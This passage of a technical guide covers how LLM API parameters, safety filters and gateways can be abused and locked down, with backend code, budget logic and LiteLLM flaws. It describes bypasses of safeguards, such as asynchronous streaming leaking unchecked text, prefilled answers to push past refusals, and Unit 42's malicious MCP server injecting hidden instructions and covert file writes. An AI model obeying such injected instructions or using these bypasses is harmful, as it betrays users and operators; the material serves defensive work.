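### Filtering a streamed answer

Streaming makes filtering harder because the user starts reading before the answer is finished. A filter can check each piece of text before releasing it, or release the text while checking it. Bedrock calls these modes synchronous and asynchronous.

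Suppose a model writes 50 tokens a second and the filter checks 50 tokens at a time, taking 100 milliseconds per check. (Microsoft estimates 50 to 100 milliseconds for its own filters.) In synchronous mode, the user waits 1.1 seconds for the first text and then receives the rest in bursts. In asynchronous mode, the first word appears at once, but if the first 50 tokens are harmful, the user receives all of them before the check begins and about five more before it ends. Those 55 tokens are roughly 40 words, enough for a short set of dangerous instructions. The application can delete the text from the screen, but a caller who reads the raw stream keeps it.

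A Bedrock guardrail can normally replace personal data, such as phone numbers, with a placeholder, but AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* says that asynchronous mode also doesn't support this masking.

By default, both AWS and Microsoft check text before releasing it. On Bedrock, a request can select asynchronous mode through the `streamProcessingMode` field. The access rule above tests only the guardrail's name, so a caller could apparently satisfy the rule and still receive text before the filter had checked it. *Announcing key updates to Responsible AI features and content filters* reports that Microsoft made asynchronous filtering available to all customers. Microsoft's setting is part of the filter configuration, so a caller could change it only by using the header to select another configuration.

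When Gemini blocks content during streaming, the application receives an error event that it has to handle. Mistral's guardrails finish before the model starts, so they delay the first word but don't affect the stream after that.

### What each platform lets the caller choose

| Platform | What the request can change | What it cannot change |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini API | The threshold for each category, including `off` | Built-in protections such as those for children |
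| Mistral | Categories, thresholds and what happens if the check fails | The moderation model's scores for a given text |
| Microsoft Foundry | Which existing configuration applies | The rules in each configuration |
| Bedrock without an access rule | Whether a guardrail applies, which one, and the streaming mode | The rules in each guardrail |
| Bedrock with the access rule | Which parts of the input the guardrail checks, and the streaming mode | Which guardrail applies |
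| Bedrock with central enforcement and tags ignored | Any additional guardrail | The enforced guardrail and its coverage of the input |

A filter setting in the request is useful when a trusted backend writes the request. A publisher could use the same model to offer schools a strict filter and adult novelists a more lenient one, choosing the threshold from each user's account. If the filter were fixed for each deployment, the publisher would need two deployments. The setting is a weakness if a user's browser can supply the value.

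### Why some users need weaker filters

Filters react to subjects as well as intentions, and some legitimate work deals mainly with the subjects they flag. Mistral's categories include requests for detailed medical advice, which a clinic's assistant may be built to answer. Google mentions video games, whose dialogue may contain violence that would be inappropriate from a shop's assistant.

An answer on Microsoft Learn, the company's documentation and support site, discusses a case where the filter blocked phrases that clinicians needed in medical transcripts. It advises the organization to apply for modified filters, with examples of the blocked phrases and evidence of how the organization protects patient data. Microsoft restricts modified filters to managed customers, so a new applicant may not qualify and could then only raise the threshold to high severity.

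The same problem is worse for content moderation, because the shop's review checker has to read threats in order to reject them. A filter on its input would block the worst reviews before the checker could judge them, and a person would have to read each one. A filter that labels reviews without blocking them would suit this job better. Safety researchers also need to switch filters off, because a test with the filter on can't show how often the model alone would comply with harmful requests.

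These cases justify a weaker filter for a particular use, and the organization accountable for that use should control the setting. A hospital can decide that its clinicians need frank descriptions of overdoses, limit who can see them, and take responsibility for the result. A patient using the hospital's public assistant has not taken on that responsibility, nor has a stranger with a copied request. The provider also has reason to keep a few protections that no customer can remove, because some customers will intend harm.

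The people accountable for a guardrail can also be too far removed from the work it affects. If a company's security team enforces one strict guardrail everywhere, the company's researchers cannot relax it, because Bedrock always applies the strictest setting. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails supports cross-account safeguards with centralized control and management* explains that administrators can attach different policies to different accounts. The research team's account can then have a more lenient guardrail, while the account that runs the public assistant keeps the strict one.

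## How providers have removed or restricted settings

Google, Microsoft and Amazon let customers configure safety filters, but Anthropic and OpenAI have been removing other settings. Callers can no longer choose a temperature for either company's most capable models, or write the beginning of an answer for newer Claude models. These changes remove some of the risks described earlier, although neither company gives security as the reason in its developer guides.

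### What Anthropic removed

The first change was a small one in May 2025, when Anthropic lowered the default top-p for all its models from 0.999 to 0.99. The server then dropped the least likely tokens up to about 1% of the total probability, instead of 0.1%. According to Anthropic's *Release Notes*, the change was meant to improve answers and reduce tool errors, and callers could still restore the old value. Later changes took choices away from callers. The dates below come from the same notes, Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* for 2026 and the company's migration guides.

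| Date | Model | What the model began to reject |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Claude Opus 4.1 | Temperature and top-p in the same request |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Prefilled answers |
| April 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Any temperature, top-p or top-k other than the default, and fixed thinking budgets |
| September 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | Forced tool calls |
| October 2026 | Claude Haiku 5.5 | Sampling settings, thinking budgets and prefilled answers |

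A prefilled answer is one that the caller begins and the model continues. Developers often prefilled an opening bracket to make the model write JSON. A thinking budget was the number of tokens that the caller allowed for reasoning. Before Anthropic removed these budgets, its *Claude 4.6 的新功能*, the Chinese edition of its guide to Opus 4.6, said that they still worked but that a future model would not support them.

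The removals still apply to the newest models. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*, for two models released in November 2026, tells developers to leave out temperature, top-p and top-k. Requests fail if they include a prefilled answer, a thinking budget or a forced tool call.

Haiku 5.5 still accepts forced tool calls, and when a call is forced, its response starts with the call, without any thinking. If the shop's assistant ran on Haiku 5.5 and had a refund tool, a visitor who could set the `tool_choice` field could make the model call that tool. The shop's own code would have to check whether the refund was justified.

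### OpenAI's link between temperature and reasoning

OpenAI restricts temperature and top-p in the same way as it restricts log-probabilities. GPT-5.2 accepts these settings only when the reasoning effort is `none`, and the original GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano reject them at every level of reasoning effort.

For the GPT-6 models, OpenAI tells developers to remove both fields at any level other than `none`. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol lack that level, so callers can't use the fields with them. Callers can still choose a temperature on GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna when the level is `none`.

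This link between temperature and effort can cause errors that an operator doesn't expect. Suppose the shop fixes the temperature at 0.2 on GPT-5.2 and lets visitors choose the effort. Any visitor who raises the effort above `none` gets an error. Changing the model can cause the same problem, because GPT-5.2 defaults to an effort of `none` and GPT-6.1 Terra defaults to `medium`. A request that sets only a temperature is therefore valid on GPT-5.2 but unsupported on GPT-6.1 Terra.

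In September 2025, Google Cloud described sampling settings as optional and warned that the available ones could differ between models. Google later recommended leaving Gemini 3 at a temperature of 1 but did not forbid other values. Operators who use models from Mistral, xAI or DeepSeek should check the documentation for each model, since those companies may not follow the same practice as Anthropic and OpenAI.

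### Stated reasons and security benefits

In its guide to migrating to Opus 5, Anthropic recommends steering the model through prompting. It adds that temperature 0, which some developers had used to get the same answer every time, never guaranteed identical outputs. Larsen's tests support this, but refusals in those tests were much more consistent at temperature 0 than at 1, so the setting was still useful.

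OpenAI's guide to GPT-5.2 doesn't explain the restriction. It suggests using reasoning effort, verbosity and the output cap to get "similar results", but none of these controls how randomly the server picks tokens.

Whatever the motive, removing the temperature setting stops callers from raising it to make an unlikely opening more likely, or from ruining the output with a value of 1.5. Removing prefilled answers probably matters more. In the earlier example, the model opened with "Sure" only 1.8% of the time at a temperature of 1. A caller who could prefill the answer could supply that word every time, although the model might still refuse afterwards.

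To continue an interrupted answer without a prefill, Anthropic suggests quoting the earlier text in the user's message. A caller can invent the quotation, but this should give them less influence than a prefill because the model processes the quotation as the user's text and generates the new answer from its first word.

Removing the settings also helps preserve the watermark with which Anthropic marks text as AI-generated. In a November entry in its *Claude Platform release notes*, Anthropic warns that text from Claude Sonnet 4.6 might not carry the watermark if the request sets a non-default temperature, top-p or top-k. Models that reject those values avoid this problem. Anthropic presents the problem as a limitation of Sonnet 4.6 and doesn't say that it influenced the decision to remove the settings.

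### Effort levels in place of numbers

Anthropic replaced the thinking budget with five effort levels: `low`, `medium`, `high`, `xhigh` and `max`. Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 5.5 migration guide* gives an example in which a request to the older Haiku 4.5 contains this field:

```json
"thinking": { "type": "enabled", "budget_tokens": 8000 }
```

On Haiku 5.5, the developer writes this instead:

```json
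"thinking": { "type": "adaptive" },
"output_config": { "effort": "medium" }
```

The model now determines how much reasoning it does, partly based on the effort level. At a low level, it may skip reasoning on a simple request. The operator can no longer limit reasoning separately and has to rely on the output cap.

An effort setting does not replace temperature as a way to get varied output. A program that suggests product names could once raise the temperature to get more variety. Raising the effort level only makes the model do more work on its suggestions, so the developer has to ask for variety in the prompt, for example by requesting ten names in different styles.

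A short list of levels is much easier to test than a range of numbers. Suppose a safety test uses 500 prompts and needs ten answers to each, which makes 5,000 answers per setting. Testing temperatures from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.1, each with ten values of top-p, would take 210 settings and just over a million answers, and would still miss the values in between. Testing five effort levels would take 25,000 answers and cover every level a caller could choose.

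The operator has to repeat the test for each new model, because the names of the effort levels don't stand for fixed amounts of work. Anthropic changed how many tokens each level uses between Opus 4.7 and Opus 5. The defaults also differ, so a developer who switches from Opus 5.5 to Fable 5.2 without setting the effort moves from `medium` to `high`.

On Fable 5.2, the effort field also affects reasoning more than the text of the request does. Fable 5.1 usually followed an instruction to answer without deliberating, but in Anthropic's tests, such an instruction did not stop Fable 5.2 from thinking at `medium` effort or above. If an operator fixes the effort at one of those levels, callers will find it harder to turn off reasoning with an instruction in the request.

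#### Risks that remain

A caller who can choose `max` effort can still make a request expensive. Higher effort can also lead to more tool calls, some of which have their own fees. In a coding product, Anthropic saw Fable 5.2, when run at levels such as `xhigh` and `max`, start extra agents to review its own work, and these agents can account for a large part of a session's cost.

Callers can also still send the same prompt repeatedly and get different answers, because fixing the temperature at its default doesn't make the answers predictable. The default in Anthropic's API was 1 in early 2025, and if it still is, answers are as random as before. Careful operators also can no longer choose a low temperature to get more consistent refusals.

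A visitor who controls the `model` field can bypass these removals by choosing a model that still accepts the old settings. Sonnet 4.6 accepts a temperature, and Haiku 4.5 accepts a prefilled answer when thinking is off, so the visitor can use these settings even if the application normally runs on Fable 5.2.

Both companies have also added ways to change the effort mid-conversation. Anthropic's API uses a system message with its own effort value, a beta feature that requires a special header. OpenAI's GPT-6 models accept a `configuration_update` item in the input, which applies until another one replaces it. If a backend checks the main effort field but copies the whole conversation from the browser, a visitor could change the effort by inserting one of these items. The fix for the shop's backend therefore has to cover the messages too.

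### What developers and researchers lose

Allowing only one of `temperature` and `top_p` broke existing software, sometimes when the user had set neither. In *Claude newer models throw error when using `temperature` and `top_p`*, a bug report for the open-source website-building system Drupal, lbesenyei described how to produce the error by running a prompt on Sonnet 4.6 without specifying the settings. The software presumably filled in both values itself. According to AWS's *Request and Response*, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 also accept only one of the two, while older models accept both.

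Opus 4.7 caused further complaints. In the forum thread *Anyone else hit breaking changes migrating from Opus 4.6 to 4.7?*, a developer argued that Anthropic should have allowed a transition period instead of a "same-day hard cutover", and asked how others now got nearly deterministic answers. The complaint is only partly fair, because Anthropic had announced the end of thinking budgets and the new rules applied only after a developer switched to the new model. But developers who wanted the better model had to accept all the removals at once.

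Libraries that support many models must track which fields each model accepts. Griptape, a Python library for building applications on language models, checks the version number in a Claude model's name against a list to decide whether the model accepts sampling settings. It has a similar rule for forced tool calls and uses another method for structured output when a model doesn't allow them. The maintainers may have to update these lists whenever Anthropic changes the rules for another model family.

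Anthropic's software libraries differ in how they handle the removed fields. Version 1.0 of its Python library, released in August 2026, no longer defines temperature, top-p or top-k, so code that passes them fails before it sends a request. Most of the other libraries still define the fields, so a developer's tools report no problem and the error appears only when the API rejects the request.

On current Claude models, researchers can't run some of the experiments that helped establish the risks. They can't repeat the temperature sweeps described earlier or start the model's response with an empty reasoning section, as Jiang and colleagues did in SafeChain. Comparisons over time also become harder, because an older model's score at temperature 0 has no direct equivalent on a newer one.

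Access to old models makes up for some of these restrictions. Anthropic retired Opus 4.1 from its own API in August 2026, but researchers can apply to keep using it. They can study how temperature affects it, though the results may not hold for its successors.

Removing the temperature setting is partly an advantage for evaluators who want to know how a deployed model behaves, because every caller gets the same temperature as in the test.

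### Rejecting a field or ignoring it

A server that doesn't support a field can return an error or ignore the field. Anthropic returns an error for a non-default temperature. OpenRouter, which resells access to many companies' models through one API, ignores the field on Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 5, so the request succeeds but the temperature has no effect.

Either method stops a caller from changing the temperature. Ignoring the field also keeps old applications running, which is convenient for a reseller whose customers often switch between models. But it can mislead callers who set the value. If an evaluator tested Opus 4.7 through OpenRouter at temperatures of 0, 0.5 and 1, all the answers would come from the default setting, and the evaluator might then report that temperature has no effect on refusals.

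An ignored limit can also be expensive. OpenRouter accepts `reasoning.max_tokens` for Opus 4.7 but ignores it. At Anthropic's price of $25 per million output tokens, a developer who set it to 2,000 might expect to pay at most 5 cents for reasoning. If the model used 20,000 reasoning tokens, the developer would pay 50 cents and receive no error.

A reseller can also start applying a field it previously ignored. Until 22 June 2026, OpenRouter ignored `reasoning.effort` on Claude 4.6 and newer models. It now passes the value to Anthropic. An application that had been sending `max` without effect could have become slower and more expensive that day without any change to its code.

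On OpenRouter, the `verbosity` field sets the effort for these models too, and it takes priority if a request contains both fields. On OpenAI's own API, `verbosity` controls the length of the answer. A company that moved from OpenAI to Claude through OpenRouter and let its users ask for longer answers might therefore give them control over the effort without realizing it.

LiteLLM's gateway software also connects applications to many models, but according to its documentation, it returns an error when a request to Fable 5.1 includes the removed settings. The same request can succeed through one intermediary and fail through another. An error is usually better for developers because it reveals the problem during testing.

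A server could also ignore a field and report that it did so. Anthropic's API does something similar with earlier reasoning when a conversation moves from Fable 5.2 to an older model. It removes the reasoning that the older model can't read and lets the request succeed. If the developer has sent a particular beta header, the API also lists each removed part in the response. A reseller that did this for temperature would keep old applications working and let an evaluator see that the setting had no effect.

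### Models that anyone can run

These removals do not affect open-weight models, which anyone can download and run with any settings their serving software allows. Modular's serving software, for example, uses the user's sampling value if there is one and the model's default otherwise.

The developer of an open-weight model can recommend a temperature but can't enforce it. Someone who runs the model privately can set any temperature and prefill any answer. An organization that offers the model through its own API can remove both options, as Anthropic did, which leaves its callers with no more control over them than Anthropic's callers have.

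## Controls for applications and gateways that pass requests on

An application operator can stop its users from changing a setting without waiting for the provider to remove it, because all their requests pass through the operator's backend, which can determine what the provider receives. A gateway can do the same for a company's staff, although it usually has to leave them more choice.

### Repairing the shop's backend

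The web shop's faulty backend copied every field of the visitor's JSON into the provider request and returned the whole response:

```js
const answer = await openai.chat.completions.create({
  model: "small-model",
  max_completion_tokens: 500,
  ...req.body
});
res.json(answer);
```

A visitor only needs to send a question and the kind of help they want. The developer therefore starts by writing a profile, a fixed set of generation settings, for each kind of help.

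```js
const PROFILES = {
  track_parcel: {
    instructions: "Answer questions about the customer's order.",
    model: "small-model",
    reasoning_effort: "low",
    max_completion_tokens: 500
  },
  compare_products: {
    instructions: "Compare products from the shop's catalogue.",
    model: "large-model",
    reasoning_effort: "medium",
    max_completion_tokens: 2000
  }
};
```

A function then checks the visitor's JSON. It accepts a task name and a text, and rejects the request if the JSON contains anything else.

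```js
function readRequest(body) {
  const { task, text, ...unknown } = body ?? {};
  if (Object.keys(unknown).length > 0) return null;
  if (typeof task !== "string" || !Object.hasOwn(PROFILES, task)) return null;
  if (typeof text !== "string" || text.length > 4000) return null;
  return { profile: PROFILES[task], text };
}
```

The code uses `Object.hasOwn` because JavaScript objects inherit built-in properties such as `constructor`. A plain lookup of `PROFILES["constructor"]` would find that property, so a visitor could name a task the developer never defined and get a request with no model or cap.

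The backend then builds the provider request from the profile:

```js
app.post("/chat", requireLogin, async (req, res) => {
  const input = readRequest(req.body);
  if (!input) return res.status(400).json({ error: "Invalid request" });

  const { instructions, ...settings } = input.profile;
  const answer = await openai.chat.completions.create({
    ...settings,
    service_tier: "default",
    safety_identifier: req.customer.anonymousId,
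    messages: [
      { role: "developer", content: instructions },
      { role: "user", content: input.text }
    ]
  });

  const choice = answer.choices[0];
  res.json({
    text: choice.message.content,
    complete: choice.finish_reason === "stop"
  });
});
```

The spread syntax (`...`) is harmless here because it copies an object supplied by the developer, not the browser. The shop now sets the speed tier and the customer's identifier, and the browser receives only the text and an indication of whether the answer is complete. On a platform that accepts filter settings in the request, such as Gemini or Mistral, each profile would also contain those settings.

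If a visitor adds `"model": "gpt-6-astra"` to the JSON, the backend returns an error and sends nothing to the provider. Ignoring the extra field would be equally safe in this code, but an error appears in the shop's logs, where it may reveal a visitor probing for weaknesses or a bug in the shop's own page. However, returning an error may break an old version of the shop's mobile app if it sends a field the backend no longer expects.

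This version answers one question at a time. For a longer conversation, the shop should store the earlier messages on its server and take only the newest one from the browser. Otherwise, a visitor could invent earlier answers by the assistant or insert an item that changes the reasoning effort mid-conversation.

### Giving callers a limited choice

Staff who use a model through a gateway often need more freedom than a shop's visitors. The following table compares four ways to limit the output cap to 2,000 tokens.

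| Method | What happens if a caller wants 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|
| Allowlist of 500, 1,000 and 2,000 | The gateway returns an error |
| Range from 1 to 2,000 | The gateway returns an error |
| Silent clamping | The gateway lowers the value to 2,000 and sends the request |
| Named profiles `short` and `long` | The caller has no field for the number and picks `long` |

An allowlist suits settings with few values, such as the model, but it can fail when the gateway checks each field separately. A company might allow 20,000-token answers from GPT-6 Luna, which cost at most one cent each, but only short answers from GPT-6 Astra. If its gateway checks the model against one list and the token cap against another, a caller can get 20,000 tokens from Astra for a dollar. Software also differs in how it treats an empty list. According to LiteLLM's *Virtual Keys*, when someone creates a key with an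 empty list of permitted routes (the addresses the key can call), LiteLLM's gateway treats the list as missing. An administrator who expected an empty list to permit nothing could create a key with more access than intended.

A range works for numeric settings, but a careless check misses values that aren't numbers. In JavaScript, `cap > 2000` is false when the cap is missing or is a word, so code that rejects a request only when this test is true would let both through. A safer check is `Number.isInteger(cap) && cap >= 1 && cap <= 2000`. An operator also can't tell from a range how the model behaves within it. In Latif and colleagues' tests, the output deteriorated between a temperature of 1 and 1.3, so tests at 0 and 1 would not justify a range up to 1.3.

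Silent clamping keeps old software running and controls cost, but the caller may not notice that an answer is incomplete or that an experiment ran at a different setting. LiteLLM avoids clamping when users create keys. If the administrator sets a maximum budget of $100 per key and a user requests $200, it rejects the request with a message that contains both numbers. If the user leaves the budget out, the key gets the maximum.

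Profiles prevent bad combinations because the operator chooses all the settings together. They fail if any caller can use any profile, so the backend has to check that the caller is allowed to use the one requested. They can also be too rigid for researchers, who may ask for a new profile every week or use their own API keys to avoid the gateway. For an application's end users, profiles are almost always the better choice. For staff, allowlists and ranges are reasonable if the gateway also checks the total cost of each request.

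### One limit under several names

Checking one field does little good if another field controls the same setting. OpenAI's chat API has used both `max_tokens` and `max_completion_tokens` for the output cap, and its newer Responses API uses `max_output_tokens`. The effort setting can appear as `reasoning_effort`, as `effort` inside a `reasoning` object, or as `effort` inside Anthropic's `output_config`.

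A gateway should convert every name for the token limit to one internal name, check the value once, and write a new request using only the name that the chosen model accepts. If a caller sends the limit under two names, returning an error is safer than choosing one. The conversion needs updating as models change. Older versions of LiteLLM adapted requests only for reasoning models whose names began with `gpt-5`, so they forwarded `max_tokens` and `temperature` to GPT-6 Astra unchanged, and OpenAI rejected the requests. That failure was harmless, but a gateway that didn't recognize a new name for the token limit could forward the value without capping it.

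The permitted values can also differ between a provider's APIs. GPT-6 Astra accepts an effort of `max` only on the Responses API, so testing only the chat API would wrongly suggest that callers can't choose `max`.

Even a single field can appear twice in the same JSON text:

```json
{ "max_completion_tokens": 500, "max_completion_tokens": 128000 }
```

When a request sets the same parameter twice, some programs keep the first value and others the last. If a gateway checks one value and forwards the original text, the provider may use the other. The gateway can remove the duplicate by writing a new request from the values it checked.

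Fallback lists need the same controls as the main request, because their entries can override its output cap. The backend should write the list itself and never accept one from a caller. Fallbacks can also raise the maximum cost of a request, even when nobody has tampered with the list. For example, a request to Claude Opus 5.5 with a 4,000-token prompt and a 2,000-token output cap can cost 5.6 cents. If a classifier stops the streamed answer just before the end, Claude Opus 5 continues from the partial text. This second attempt can cost up to 8 cents, because the partial text adds to its input. An operator who permits this fallback should budget 13.6 cents for the request.

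### Reserving the maximum cost

The backend can use the upper bound on a request's cost to enforce a budget before it spends any money. It keeps daily totals of what it has spent and what it has reserved for unfinished requests.

1. Before sending a request, it calculates the maximum cost.
2. It adds this amount to the reserved total if the budget has room for it. If not, it refuses the request.
3. It sends the request.
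4. When the response arrives, it calculates the actual cost from the reported token counts, removes the reservation and adds the actual cost to the spent total.

Suppose the shop has a budget of $20 a day and uses GPT-6 Astra, which costs $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. A prompt of 4,000 tokens costs 4 cents, and an answer of up to 2,000 tokens costs at most 10 cents, so each request reserves 14 cents. The budget covers 142 such reservations at once, for a total of $19.88.

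If the cap were 128,000 tokens, each request would reserve $6.44, and only three would fit.

Most answers are much shorter than the cap. If a typical answer has 400 tokens, the request costs 6 cents, and the backend releases the other 8 cents when the response arrives. With the smaller cap, the shop could answer about 330 questions like this in a day, one after another. With the larger cap, it could answer about 227, because it would have to refuse new requests once less than $6.44 was left. A needlessly high cap therefore makes part of the budget unusable, even if no answer comes close to the cap.

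The reservation must use the highest price that can apply. At OpenAI's rate for storing the prompt in a cache, $12.50 per million tokens, each request could cost up to 15 cents and only 133 requests would fit. The backend also needs a reliable count of the input tokens, including its own instructions. A character limit gives only a rough estimate of that count, since some languages use many more tokens per character than English.

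The check and the reservation in step 2 have to happen as one operation. If $0.20 is left and two servers look at the balance at the same moment, each sees enough for a request of $0.14, and together they overspend. A database can prevent this with a single command, here with amounts in cents:

```sql
UPDATE budgets
SET reserved = reserved + 14
WHERE day = CURRENT_DATE
  AND spent + reserved + 14 <= 2000;
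```

If the command changes a row, the backend sends the request. If it changes none, the budget is full.

#### Why counting requests is not enough

A limit on the number of requests doesn't limit how much each request costs. A shop that allows 142 requests a day spends at most $19.88 a day if the cap is 2,000 tokens per request, but up to $914 if a caller can raise the cap to 128,000. A limit on tokens per minute works better, but it still counts a token from GPT-6 Luna the same as one from GPT-6 Astra, which costs a hundred times as much.

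Retries can multiply the cost without any further action by the user. If the shop's web page, backend and gateway each try a failing request up to three times, one click can lead to 27 provider requests and raise the maximum cost from 14 cents to $3.78. Every attempt needs its own reservation. When a request times out, the provider may still finish the answer and charge for it, so the backend should keep the reservation until it confirms the outcome.

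Parallel requests can exceed a budget that counts only past spending. If 500 requests arrive together at the start of the day, the backend checks each one against a recorded spend of zero and accepts them all, which can cost the shop $70. If the backend reserves each request's maximum cost before sending it on, it refuses the 143rd request.

Agents are the hardest case, because one user message can start a long series of requests, and the application usually resends the whole conversation with each one. Suppose an agent starts with 4,000 tokens, and each step adds 2,000 that it writes and 1,000 from a tool. After 25 steps it has sent a million input tokens and generated 50,000, which costs $12.50 at GPT-6 Astra's standard prices. Multiplying the cost of the first step by 25 would give only $3.50. The backend therefore has to recalculate the reservation at every step, and all the steps should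 draw on the same budget for the task, as should any other agents the agent starts.

If the whole shop shares one budget, a single customer can use it up and leave the assistant unavailable to everyone else. The backend can prevent this by reserving each request against two budgets, one for the shop and a smaller one for that customer.

### What LiteLLM's gateway enforces

LiteLLM's gateway uses this method. An administrator stores the provider's key in the gateway and gives each person or team a virtual key, which works only in the gateway and has its own list of models. According to LiteLLM's *Budgets, Rate Limits*, the gateway reserves the maximum cost of a request by default and replaces it with the actual cost afterwards. If a request has no output cap, the gateway uses the model's configured limit. For a GPT-6 Astra request without a cap, it would therefore reserve about $6.40 for the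 output, so developers have a good reason to set one.

Budgets can apply to a key, a user, a team, a customer or the whole gateway. A key can have several budgets at once, for example $10 a day and $100 a month, so that one day of heavy use doesn't exhaust the monthly budget. For agents, LiteLLM can limit requests and spending in each session. Its example allows 25 requests and $5. The agent described above would reach $5 during its fifteenth step.

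The documentation also describes many cases in which a budget doesn't limit what an administrator might expect.

| Situation | What happens |
|---|---|
| The gateway has no database | It ignores the global budget and only logs a warning when it starts |
| Several instances run without Redis, a shared data store | Each instance enforces the budget separately |
| Redis restarts with old data | A key may spend more than its budget until the gateway corrects the total |
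| A key belongs to a team | The owner's personal budget does not apply |
| A caller submits a batch job | The gateway learns the full cost only when the job finishes |
| A model has a configured price of zero | The gateway skips all budget checks |
| A request exceeds the rate limit for one model | If the administrator has configured a fallback, the request succeeds on another model |

LiteLLM's *Production rollout* advises using Redis when running more than one instance of the gateway. Without Redis, four instances with a budget of $20 could spend up to $80. A setting named `fail_closed_budget_enforcement` makes the gateway check spending against the database and reject requests if it can't verify the total with either Redis or the database. The assistant therefore stops working if both fail at once, which a shop may accept more easily than a hospital. Another setting enforces a model's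 rate limit by turning off fallback when a caller exceeds it.

If the gateway doesn't release reservations after requests finish, it refuses new requests even though money is left in the budget. LiteLLM lets administrators switch reservations off as a temporary fix, but parallel requests can then exceed the budget.

LiteLLM applies customer budgets based on the `user` value in each request, and gives the default budget even to names it has never seen. A visitor who can edit that field could presumably get a new budget by inventing a name, so the application's backend should set the value from the customer's login. For abuse reports to the provider, LiteLLM can replace the caller's `user` value with an identifier derived from the virtual key, but this option is off by default.

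Rules for creating keys can have a similar gap. A company may run its own code to check every new key, for instance to require an expiry date. LiteLLM's older hook for this runs only when someone creates a key, so a user can create a key with an expiry date and then remove the date. A newer hook, `custom_key_policy`, also runs when someone edits or regenerates a key.

### Flaws in the gateway itself

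A gateway holds a whole company's provider keys and sees every prompt and answer, so someone who takes it over gets all of them. In 2026, researchers found several serious flaws in LiteLLM, two of which were the same kind of mistake as the shop's.

Obsidian Security's *Breaking LiteLLM* describes how an ordinary user could become an administrator. When a user created a key, LiteLLM stored the list of permitted routes from the request without checking whether the user was entitled to them. The user could therefore create a key for administrators' routes, including one that updated user accounts. That route accepted a new value for `user_role`, so the user could change their own role to administrator. This is almost exactly the textbook case of mass assignment, even though companies install LiteLLM to control such fields.

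A third flaw let the new administrator run code on the server. Obsidian Security rated the whole chain 9.9 out of 10. The Hacker News (2026), a security news site, reported that version 1.83.14-stable, released in May, contains all the fixes.

Other flaws concerned the login check. *Security Update*, by LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, Dholakia and Jaffer, disclosed an SQL injection flaw in the code that verifies API keys. Such a flaw lets an attacker's input become part of a database command. It affected versions 1.81.16 to 1.83.6. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-388* (2026) describes a way to reach management routes without logging in, under specific conditions. The gateway determined the requested route from an address that included the `Host` header, which the caller sets.

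Attackers can also target the software before a company installs it. On 24 March 2026, two compromised versions of LiteLLM appeared on PyPI, the public collection of Python packages. They were available for about 40 minutes, according to *Security Townhall Updates*, a post by the same two executives.

Gateways can still be worth using despite these flaws, because the alternative is often to give provider keys to every team. But anyone with an administrator's account on a gateway can raise every budget in it, so a company also needs limits that can't be changed through the gateway. The company can set a spending limit with the provider, use a separate provider key for each project, and keep the gateway's management routes off the public internet.

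### When a tool requests text from the model

Requests to a model can also come from the tools an application uses. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024, connects applications such as coding assistants to outside tools, which run in programs called MCP servers. Normally the application calls the tool, but a feature called sampling lets the MCP server ask the application to run a prompt on the user's model and send back the result.

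A tool that summarizes files could use this to get a good summary without having a model of its own. A shortened request might look like this:

```json
{
  "method": "sampling/createMessage",
  "params": {
    "messages": [{
      "role": "user",
      "content": { "type": "text", "text": "Summarize this file: ..." }
    }],
    "modelPreferences": { "hints": [{ "name": "large-model" }] },
    "maxTokens": 4000
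  }
}
```

The MCP server proposes a model name and token limit. The application can choose another model, lower the limit, change the prompt or refuse the request, and it can review the answer before the server receives it. This division of control is sound because the user, not the tool's author, pays for the tokens, but it works only if the application uses that control.

Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, tested what a malicious MCP server could do with the feature. The researchers built a working code summarizer, connected it to a widely used coding assistant, which they did not name, and tried three attacks.

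In the first case, the tool added a hidden instruction to write a fictional story after the summary. The model wrote about 1,000 extra words at the user's expense. The user saw only the summary, because the assistant condensed the tool's output before showing it. At GPT-6 Astra's price, the story would cost about 7 cents, but a popular tool could do this thousands of times a day, and could request text that the tool's author wanted to use.

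The second attack made the model include an instruction in its answer, which became part of the conversation. From then on, the assistant replied in pirate speak. A real attacker would choose a less obvious instruction. In the third attack, the hidden text made the model call another tool that wrote a file to the user's computer. The assistant mentioned the file in the summary, where the user was unlikely to notice it.

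Unit 42 concludes that sampling lacks robust built-in security controls. Its evidence comes from one assistant, and it notes that others may show the full output or warn the user. The attacks also require the user to have already connected a malicious server. The results still show that an application can support sampling without applying the checks that make it safe.

A token limit helps only against the first attack, and only if it is close to what the task needs. The proposed 4,000 tokens would let the model write both a short summary and a story, while a cap of 500 would fit the summary but leave little room for the story. The other two attacks need very few tokens. To prevent them, the application has to keep the tool's request separate from the main conversation and ask the user before any tool runs. Unit 42 recommends both measures, and limits on how often an MCP server can make requests.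 It also suggests searching for suspicious phrases, but this is probably the weakest of the defenses because attackers can easily reword an instruction.

The repaired backend is a good example for such an application to follow. The application could treat each MCP server as a caller with a fixed profile and its own small budget, and use the server's proposed model and token limit only to choose among values the user has already approved.

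### Testing the limits

A test should check what reaches the provider, because a backend can return an error to the caller and still send the request. Developers can replace the provider with a small program that records every request it receives. The following tests cover the shop's backend and a gateway with a cap of 2,000 tokens.

| Test | Correct result |
|---|---|
| A visitor adds `model` to the shop's JSON | Error, and no provider request |
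| A visitor names the task `constructor` | Error, and no provider request |
| A developer adds a profile without an output cap | The backend does not start |
| A caller sends a cap of −1, 0, 2,001, `"2000"` or `null` | Error, and no provider request |
| A caller omits the cap | The provider request contains the gateway's default |
| A caller sends two names for the cap with different values | Error, and no provider request |
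| A caller adds a fallback with a cap of 64,000 | Error, and no provider request |
| A caller names a model that is not on the list | Error, and no provider request |
| 200 requests of $0.14 arrive at once, with a budget of $20 | The provider receives 142, and the backend refuses 58 |

In the last test, the replacement provider should hold back its answers until all 200 requests have arrived. Otherwise, the backend would release some reservations early and correctly accept more than 142 requests. Tests of any gateway that accepts the `n` field should also include the very large value that crashed vLLM.

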